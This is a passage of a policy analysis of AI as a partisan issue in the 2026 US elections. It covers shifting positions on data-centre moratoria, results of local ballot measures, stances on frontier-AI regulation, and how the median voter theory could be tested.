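Two other findings suggest that party cues would be weaker in real campaigns over AI. *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues* (Skytte 2025) tested real news reports, which contain much more than the parties' positions, and found that they barely changed people's policy views. Robison's *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* found in three experiments that people followed their party much less when they learned that lobbyists and donors were behind its position. AI companies and their investors spent heavily on the 2026 elections, so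 opponents of a candidate who favors light regulation can easily give voters that information.

Partisan labels can affect trust in AI products too. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss a mistaken belief about economic policy with ChatGPT. A short warning that the chatbot was biased against their party made it 28% less persuasive. If politicians tie AI companies to one party, the other party's voters may find the companies' safety claims less persuasive.

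### How close is the comparison with climate change?

Many people in AI policy fear that AI will divide the parties as climate change did. In 1988 the Republican George H. W. Bush ran for president promising to fight the greenhouse effect. The sociologists Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright found that in 1997 about half of each party's supporters thought global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three quarters of Democrats thought so, but only about two in five Republicans did. Between those years, George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto climate treaty, fossil fuel companies paid for campaigns against regulation, and the Democrat Al Gore became the best-known advocate of climate action.

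Some of the same conditions exist in AI policy. A wealthy industry is funding candidates who favour light rules, and a Republican president has mostly taken its side. The public also seems ready to divide. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians that sorted people by whom they expected AI to help or harm. Those who saw AI as a threat wanted policies to prevent job losses, optimists preferred retraining, and the two outlooks already matched party loyalties. The researchers warn that politicians could exploit this division. They surveyed people only once, however, so the results can't show whether it is growing.

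Majorities of both parties' supporters favour rules on AI, whereas they seem much more divided on climate change today. But they also agreed about climate change in 1997, so their agreement on AI may not last. Other differences between the two issues may matter more. The AI industry is divided, with one network of donors funding efforts to get stricter rules, whereas fossil fuel companies mostly took the same side. Prominent Republicans such as Hawley and Steve Bannon attack AI companies, so Republican voters hear both sides from within their own party. And data centres are already bringing AI's downsides to Republican areas, while the worst effects of climate change seemed distant in the 1990s.

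The partisan gap on climate took about a decade to open. AI has only just become a partisan issue, so we would expect to see today's agreement even if AI were going to follow the same path.

### Does a partisan sponsor block a law or make it possible?

AI safety advocates have disagreed for years about working with partisan allies. Some would do almost anything to avoid it. They expect that once the cause becomes associated with one party, the other party's voters will come to oppose it and Congress will deadlock, as it did over climate. A populist attack on technology bosses might appeal to some conservatives, but it could put off everyone else if advocates make it too partisan.

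Research on climate change supports the worry. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula studied decades of news coverage and concluded that Republican voters had probably reacted against Democratic politicians, whose messages appeared more often than those of Republican sceptics. By that reasoning, Bernie Sanders could turn Republicans against a ban on superintelligence even if no Republican leader campaigned against it.

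Other advocates reply that politicians easily ignore an idea that everybody mildly supports. A party that adopts a cause gives it staff, money, a place on the agenda and officials who will carry it out. Even in opposition, the party can hold hearings and use its power in the states. S. 2938, the AI bill that the Republican Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, still hasn't become law. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which did become law, came from Democrats in states that Democrats control.

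Both sides can cite climate policy. Democrats passed the largest climate law in American history in 2022 without any Republican votes, and Republicans repealed much of it in their own budget law in 2025. Both parties could avoid the Senate's 60-vote rule because budget bills need only a simple majority. But such bills must deal mainly with taxes and spending, so safety duties for AI developers would be unlikely to qualify.

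A partisan sponsor therefore looks like an advantage in a state that one party controls and a disadvantage in the Senate. To pass a federal law, advocates need visible supporters in both parties. Party cues also weakened in the energy experiment when both parties had visible supporters. A few well-known Republicans who keep supporting mandatory standards could be enough to stop Republican voters from seeing the policy as a Democratic one.

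Trump could probably do more than any of them to bring Republicans along, but his support might turn Democrats against regulation. In the Politico experiment, Trump's opponents would give up about $33 a month in savings to resist a bill he supported. Most Democrats already want stricter rules than the country has, though, so they would have to oppose something they had been asking for.

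## Whether candidates moved towards the median in the 2026 US elections

On 3 November 2026 Democrats won control of both houses of Congress, in the first American elections where AI was a common campaign subject. Over the summer the Washington Post had examined 1,200 campaign websites and found AI among the issues in nearly 40% of contests, according to World Journal's *選民對AI焦慮成候選人聚焦政見 關注度勝以色列、種族主義*. The elections can therefore test the median voter theory, which predicts that candidates of both parties would move towards the majority view as the vote approached, and that those who stayed far from it would lose votes.

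By September a large majority opposed a data centre near their homes, though respondents to the AI Policy Institute's June survey narrowly preferred a site with safeguards to a ban. A candidate at the median would have wanted to halt building until it was regulated. On frontier AI, the median voter seemed to want mandatory standards, probably strict ones. Candidates moved a long way on data centres and much less on frontier AI.

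### Texas: from "epicenter" to a freeze

Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, made one of the sharpest changes in position. The Texas Tribune's *Gov. Greg Abbott broadens moratorium on data center approvals* (2026) and National Law Review's *Texas Pauses All Environmental Permitting for Data Centers* (2026) give the dates.

| Date | Abbott's position |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | wants Texas to be an "epicenter of AI development" |
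| 10 June 2026 | tells regulators to make data centres pay for all the electrical infrastructure they need |
| 3 August 2026 | halts new connections to the main state grid until regulators have audited the projects |
| 21 September 2026 | halts environmental permits for data centres as well |

Abbott called his August order a pause on all new data centres, but the grid operator said it could delay only sites that wanted at least 75 megawatts, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott orders TCEQ to pause environmental permits for data centers* (2026). The order also did not cover sites that planned their own power plants. The September order closed much of that gap on paper. But in October the campaign group Public Citizen identified at least six construction permits that the state's environmental agency had approved since the September order. The agency replied that it had suspended them, according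 to Foxhall's *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits* (2026).

Abbott's Democratic opponent, the state representative Gina Hinojosa, said his pause was one "in name only". In a video on 22 October she promised to stop all data centre approvals until the legislature passed laws to protect Texans. She wanted operators to hire union labour, protect local water, pay for their own electrical infrastructure and give up the confidentiality agreements that keep information from residents, according to Infobae's *Texas mantendrá congelados los nuevos centros de datos* (2026).

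By election day both candidates for governor were therefore promising a halt, but with different conditions for ending it. Abbott's depended on an audit that the grid operator expected to finish in December, and Hinojosa's depended on new laws, which could take much longer.

Both nominees in the Texas Senate race, the Republican Ken Paxton and the Democrat James Talarico, wanted to end the state's sales tax break for data centres (Cleanview, *Voters Will Soon Decide the Fate of America's Trillion Dollar AI Buildout*, 2026). Paxton, the state's attorney general, also wanted data centres to be criminally liable if they power chatbots that endanger children. Nazzaro and Frazin list him with Abbott among the Republicans who abruptly changed their views as the backlash grew.

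### Both parties moved in the same direction

Ohio had a similar contest for governor. The Democrat, Amy Acton, asked the legislature for a conditional moratorium. The Republican, Vivek Ramaswamy, promised to order a halt to approvals on his first day in office, until lawmakers passed a bill making data centres give nearby residents free electricity. CBS News judged in *Data center boom puts Republicans in a bind before midterm elections* (2026) that he had gone further than Acton. Downs thought that a party that leapt past a rival would lose voters' trust, but Ramaswamy seems to have thought the risk worth taking.

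The Ohio Senate race was less symmetrical. Former senator Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, called the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers" because Husted had courted the industry as lieutenant governor. Brown promised to make operators pay the full cost of their power. Husted answered with a bill to protect other customers from those costs, and pointed out that Brown had previously supported data centres. According to Clark's *Data Centers Are on the Ballot* (2026), the House passed such a bill in September by 417 to 3, but Senate Democrats refused to take it up, and many people suspected them of wanting to hurt Husted's chances.

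The spatial models assume that a party can change position whenever it likes. A senator who holds the minority view in a national debate can change position in a speech, but passing a law would have been much stronger evidence that Husted's change was sincere, and his opponents were able to block one.

In Michigan the Republican Senate nominee, Mike Rogers, backed a one-year moratorium on new data centres in the state. His Democratic opponent, Abdul El-Sayed, held a rally in front of an OpenAI data centre under construction. El-Sayed could not attack Rogers for being more permissive on the issue, so he attacked his independence instead. He told a local news station that Rogers would put Trump's wishes ahead of voters, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Trump breaks with many Republican midterm candidates, voters on key tech issues*.

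Wisconsin's Republican nominee for governor, Tom Tiffany, began calling his opponent "Data Center David Crowley". Earlier in the year, Tiffany had praised the technology and voted to speed up AI infrastructure, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Data center backlash scrambles US midterm politics* (2026). By September he wanted tighter regulation and an end to the state's tax incentives, though not a ban.

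Democrats in office also changed their positions. New York became the first state with a moratorium when Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a one-year halt to large new data centres. Axios reported that the White House accused Democrats of wanting to "stifle innovation", and that supporters of a longer halt toured rural and Republican-leaning parts of the state to press Hochul to sign a further bill. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois revoked data centres' tax breaks, and Governor Josh Shapiro's administration in Pennsylvania began to criticise "irresponsible" projects. Axios called both stark reversals.

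Frank Pallone, a centrist congressman from New Jersey, won his primary in June against a challenger who had accused him of doing nothing about electricity bills. A few weeks later, he defied his party's leaders and backed a proposal to ban data centres nationwide. He no longer had to fear that challenger, so he may have been thinking of the November election, or he may have changed his mind.

Much of each party's leadership started on the lax side of the median, because both parties had welcomed the industry. Voters then moved towards strictness, and politicians followed. The timing fits this sequence, since opposition to local data centres rose sharply in the first half of 2026 and Abbott's orders date from June to September. In Downs's example, by contrast, the parties approach the median from opposite sides.

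Some gaps between the parties' candidates remained. In Georgia's race for governor, the Democrat, Keisha Lance Bottoms, wanted a statewide pause, while the Republican, Rick Jackson, wanted each community to decide. Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, said in an August debate that "we need to build data centers". Republicans also had more reason to hesitate about opposing data centres. Helhoski reported in *Data Centers Are a Potent, Bipartisan Battleground in the Midterms* that 75% of Democrats but only 47% of Republicans opposed their construction in a September New York Times/Siena poll.

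Members of Congress were further apart than candidates in close races. Newsweek's AI Policy Scorecard, published in September, rated them on their votes, sponsored bills and public statements. On data centres, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. A higher score means more support for building. On national security, where both parties want to compete with China, the averages were closer, at 4.4 for Republicans and 3.9 for Democrats, according to Newsroom America's *Newsweek Maps Congress on AI as Putin Aide Warns on Trade* (2026).

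The scorecard can't show whether the parties converged, because it gives one score for a whole record. A senator who voted for tax breaks in 2025 and called for a moratorium in August 2026 might get a middling score. It also leaves out most challengers, and many sitting members hold safe seats where they had little reason to move. Still, it is a reason not to judge the parties only by the candidates who made the news.

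### Forty of 41 local contests

Voters in ten states also decided 41 local ballot contests about data centres, and the side opposed to development won all but one. They passed 27 measures that restricted or criticised data centres and rejected 13 proposals that would have helped developers, according to Mills. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a rule that would have required public hearings before the city approved large industrial projects. (Other outlets counted between 45 and 47 measures, depending on what they included, with much the same result.)

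Many of the margins were large. Sunbury, Ohio, banned large data centres with 79% of the vote, and Perry, in the north-east of the state, approved restrictions with 87%, according to WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that 77% of voters across all the contests sided against development.

That share is close to what one would expect from the AI Policy Institute's survey, in which 73% of people with an opinion preferred a local ban to a data centre with no AI-specific rules. Most of the ballots similarly gave voters a choice between a restriction and nothing. Presumably few offered a choice between a ban and a well-regulated site, and in the survey the ban lost to that alternative.

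Lawyers who studied the measures found many of them "targeted rather than categorical" (*Data Centers on the Ballot*, National Law Review, 2026). Some last only 180 days, and the most common type caps a site's electricity demand, usually at 25 megawatts. For large AI developers, though, such a cap is close to a ban. In Upper Sandusky, Ohio, one company had proposed a 150-megawatt power plant for a single data centre.

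These towns were not a random sample of the country. The Cato Institute objected in *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) that Ohio accounted for 21 of the contests. More than half of the measures also began with citizens' petitions, which people organise where they are already angry. But the votes show that the anger crossed party lines. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas among the places that passed restrictions.

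Piqua, Ohio, is the clearest case of politicians losing office over their position. Voters there banned data centres by two to one and, on the same day, recalled three city commissioners, including the mayor and vice mayor, who had approved a Meta data centre a year earlier (WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026)). A recall is a vote on particular officials, usually over one decision, so national politics can explain much less of the result than in a Senate race.

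### Few candidates backed a pause on AI itself

Candidates for governor in at least 12 states campaigned for data centre moratoria, according to Mother Jones' *Anti-populism is reshaping American politics* (2026). Support for halting frontier AI was far rarer, and none of the nearly 20 possible Democratic presidential candidates Axios approached endorsed it. Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders co-wrote the bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, but only Casar was on the ballot.

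Among the candidates in the Texas, Ohio and Michigan races, Rogers seems to have come closest to the median. He wanted to "slow down development of AI" so that the government and its partners could catch up, and called for a national security framework. Slower development is close to the median response in Quinnipiac's September poll and some way short of a halt. Paxton campaigned on protecting children from chatbots and took no position on the dangers of frontier models. Talarico wanted comprehensive federal guardrails, but his platform dealt mainly with jobs and AI chip exports.

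Democrats did become more specific about frontier AI after 8 September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with the warning that also changed the debate in Britain. Within a day at least 22 elected leaders, most of them Democrats, had replied to Coxon with calls for regulation, according to The Big Picture's *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (2026). Several were people who had avoided Axios's question:

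- Ro Khanna called for a federal agency and for criminal penalties for releasing models without certification.
- Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut wanted a system that "allows the research to continue" safely.
- Gavin Newsom ordered California to speed up a law on independent oversight and emergency shutdown.
- Shapiro asked for federal rules on outside audits and transparency.

Jon Ossoff, a Democrat seeking re-election to the Senate in Georgia, wanted inspectors in AI laboratories, new laws and an international treaty (Boston 25 News, *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals*). These are all forms of mandatory standards, and Khanna's certification is near the strict end. Some Republicans moved in the same direction by co-sponsoring bills on audits and kill switches (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*,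 2026). Congress then recessed for the campaign without passing any of these bills.

Oz Amram, who built a public tracker of politicians' statements, counted 42 senators (42%) and 120 representatives (28%) in the next Congress who have taken catastrophic risk from AI seriously (Amram, *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, 2026). The AI model Claude assigned the first grades. Amram then checked the grades for nearly all the senators but for fewer of the representatives, so the House figure is less reliable. A politician can take the risk seriously and still oppose a pause.

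The median voter theory predicts this pattern, since most voters prefer standards to a halt. But the candidates may have had simpler reasons. A detailed policy would have won them few votes, and some of them may have found Coxon's warning convincing. Supporting a data centre moratorium also lets politicians be tough on AI companies without explaining how to stop a training run.

### Trump: a new tone and an old policy

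President Trump wasn't on the ballot, but Republican candidates had to contend with his statements. He hardly changed his position on data centres, while they changed theirs. He wrote that communities opposing the sites want to end up "backwards and poor", and called Abbott's August pause a mistake. In October he told a rally in Ohio that without data centres the money would go to China.

His language on frontier AI changed more:

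- **14 September.** He called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". Around the same time he described himself as the only guardrail that AI needs.
- **29 September.** He signed the White House accord with six AI companies.
- **Early November.** "I don't mind guardrails," he said, provided that they don't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026).
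- **19 November.** He told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

One way to tell whether a candidate has moved or is just being vague is to check which policies a new statement rules out. Saying that one doesn't mind guardrails rules out almost nothing, while the later remark about robust regulation rules out the stricter kinds of mandatory standards. The accord was a real step because it gave companies specific things to do, but it is as voluntary as the system for sharing models that Trump had set up in June. His policy therefore relied on voluntary commitments from June to November. It became more detailed after September, but most of the change was in tone.

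Trump's stance is also a poor test of the theory, because he can't run for president again and so has less reason than Abbott or Husted to follow voters. His administration softened a little on data centres. On 21 October he suggested that developers pay communities a "dividend". Three days after the election his economic adviser Kevin Hassett said there was plenty of room for data centres to grow and, according to accounts of the interview, added that communities should decide (Freedom Bunker's *Texas Governor-Elect Wants Data Center Pause; White House Says 'Communities' Should Decide* (2026)).

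### Whether positions decided the results

Some Republicans had expected to pay for being slow. Sid Miller, the Texas agriculture commissioner, said in August that the Democrats were right about data centres and that his own party would lose elections over them. Abbott, Paxton and Husted did all lose. But the candidates' results follow their party much more closely than their movement:

| Candidate | Party | Moved against data centres? | Result |
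|---|---|---|---|
| Abbott, Texas governor | Republican | yes, from June | lost |
| Paxton, Texas Senate | Republican | yes | lost |
| Husted, Ohio Senate | Republican | partly, with a bill on electricity costs | lost |
| Graham, South Carolina Senate | Republican | no | lost |
| Brown, Ohio Senate | Democrat | yes, after supporting them earlier | won |
| Shapiro, Pennsylvania governor | Democrat | yes | won |

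Six well-known candidates are weak evidence, and the national swing to the Democrats was large enough to beat many Republicans whatever they said about AI. Democrats won at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, and carried Texas by 11 points, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Wiblin, who favours strong AI laws, ranks AI as perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest cause of the backlash against Republicans. Graham lost a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024 (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, 2026). She may have lost votes by not changing her position, but Republicans who changed theirs were losing too.

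Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology policy group Chamber of Progress, said the election was about Trump and the economy and called other readings "wish-casting". That is too dismissive, because data centres were an economic issue for many voters, who linked them to their electricity bills.

Democrats who featured data centres in their campaign advertisements tended to do worse than those who didn't, according to an analysis cited by the magazine Reason. Reason suggested that nearly all candidates had turned against data centres, so Democrats could no longer stand out by doing the same. This fits the spatial model, in which an issue that both sides have converged on gives voters no reason to choose between the candidates, even though they still care about it. Another possible explanation is that campaigns ran these advertisements mostly in difficult races, where Democrats would have done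 worse anyway.

Republicans may also have gained less from converging late than the model predicts. Hinojosa dismissed Abbott's audit as an attempt "to protect his election chances, not the people of Texas", according to Texas Public Radio's *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers* (2026), and the permits that got through made her accusation easier to believe. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign manager who now runs the Alliance for Secure AI, thought an earlier and stronger stand might have helped Abbott but, given the margin, doubted it would have saved him.

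Brown had also changed sides, and it did him no obvious harm. Voters may forgive a switch more easily in a challenger, who has no recent decisions to defend, than in a governor whose agencies are still issuing permits. Husted was also tied to the reputation of his party, whose president was praising data centres in Husted's state, and he could not change that reputation by changing his own position.

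### What a better test would look like

Researchers would first need to record the position of every candidate, including obscure ones, at the start of the year and again before the vote. The people classifying the positions shouldn't know who won. Otherwise they might describe a loser's shift as late and half-hearted and a winner's as sincere.

Comparing candidates who moved with those who didn't would still mislead, because candidates in trouble have the most reason to move. Suppose, with invented numbers, that polls taken before any switches showed Republicans who later turned against data centres losing 15 points compared with the previous election, and those who stayed put losing 10. If the first group then lost 12 points and the second lost 10, the results alone would suggest that switching lost candidates 2 points, while comparing the results with the polls would suggest that it gained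 them 3.

Comparing areas within a single race would remove some of these problems. Everyone in Texas had the same two candidates for governor and the same national news, but only some people lived near a proposed data centre. If Hinojosa gained more in those areas than in otherwise similar ones, data centres would be a likely reason. Developers favour rural land near power lines, so researchers would have to compare these areas with other rural areas. This would measure how much the issue mattered, but not whether Abbott's change of position helped him.

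An experiment would better measure how much voters discount a candidate's late change of policy. Researchers could describe invented candidates to voters and randomly vary their party, their current policy and whether they had adopted it two years or two months ago. They could then compare support for the recent adopters with support for the earlier ones. The experiment could also include a candidate who wants a pause on frontier AI, a position that real campaigns hardly tested.

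### What the winners have promised

Hinojosa takes office on 19 January 2027. Two days after her victory, she told CNN that Texas needed to stop what it was doing with data centres until it had laws to protect people, as The Korea Times' *Texas governor-elect says state will have laws to shield citizens* (2026) reported. She added that she didn't hate data centres, only the way they were taking advantage of Texas. She has since said she doesn't think she can stop projects already approved.

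Extending Abbott's freeze is largely within a governor's power. Ending the tax breaks and giving communities a say will probably need the legislature, where Democrats have won the House but Republicans still control the Senate. Agreement looks possible. Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits* reports that Senator Charles Perry filed a bill on 12 November on cooling, water reporting, grid connections and tax breaks, with a majority of the Senate as joint authors. A halt that ends in such rules would be near the median voter's position on data centres.

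The promises could also affect frontier AI, though Hinojosa didn't campaign on that. According to Freedom Bunker, Goldman Sachs estimated that Texas has about a quarter of the data centre capacity that companies plan to build in the United States, and that states likely to impose restrictions have about 45%. By midday on 5 November the Nasdaq share index had fallen more than 5%, which Freedom Bunker attributed to fears of moratoria.

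Ohio's campaigners are going beyond town charters and collecting signatures to put a state constitutional amendment on the 2027 ballot. It would prohibit data centres above 25 megawatts. Sanders has used the local results to argue for a national halt.

The winners in Washington have described priorities more than policies. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that the Democratic Party now considers action on AI urgent. Casar wants the House majority to make it a top priority to protect people's "jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires". Chris Van Hollen, who is running against Chuck Schumer for leader of the Senate Democrats, has said that frontier models already pose risks to all of humanity.

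An AI safety law would need at least four Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate. Overriding a Trump veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin therefore expects Congress to begin with measures both parties like, such as protecting AI models from theft and tightening controls on chip exports, and to attach other measures to bills the president has to sign.

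Investigations are easier to start because they don't need Trump's signature. Senator Ed Markey, who in May had promised only hearings, said after the election that technology companies would have to "plant new forests" to supply the paper for the subpoenas.
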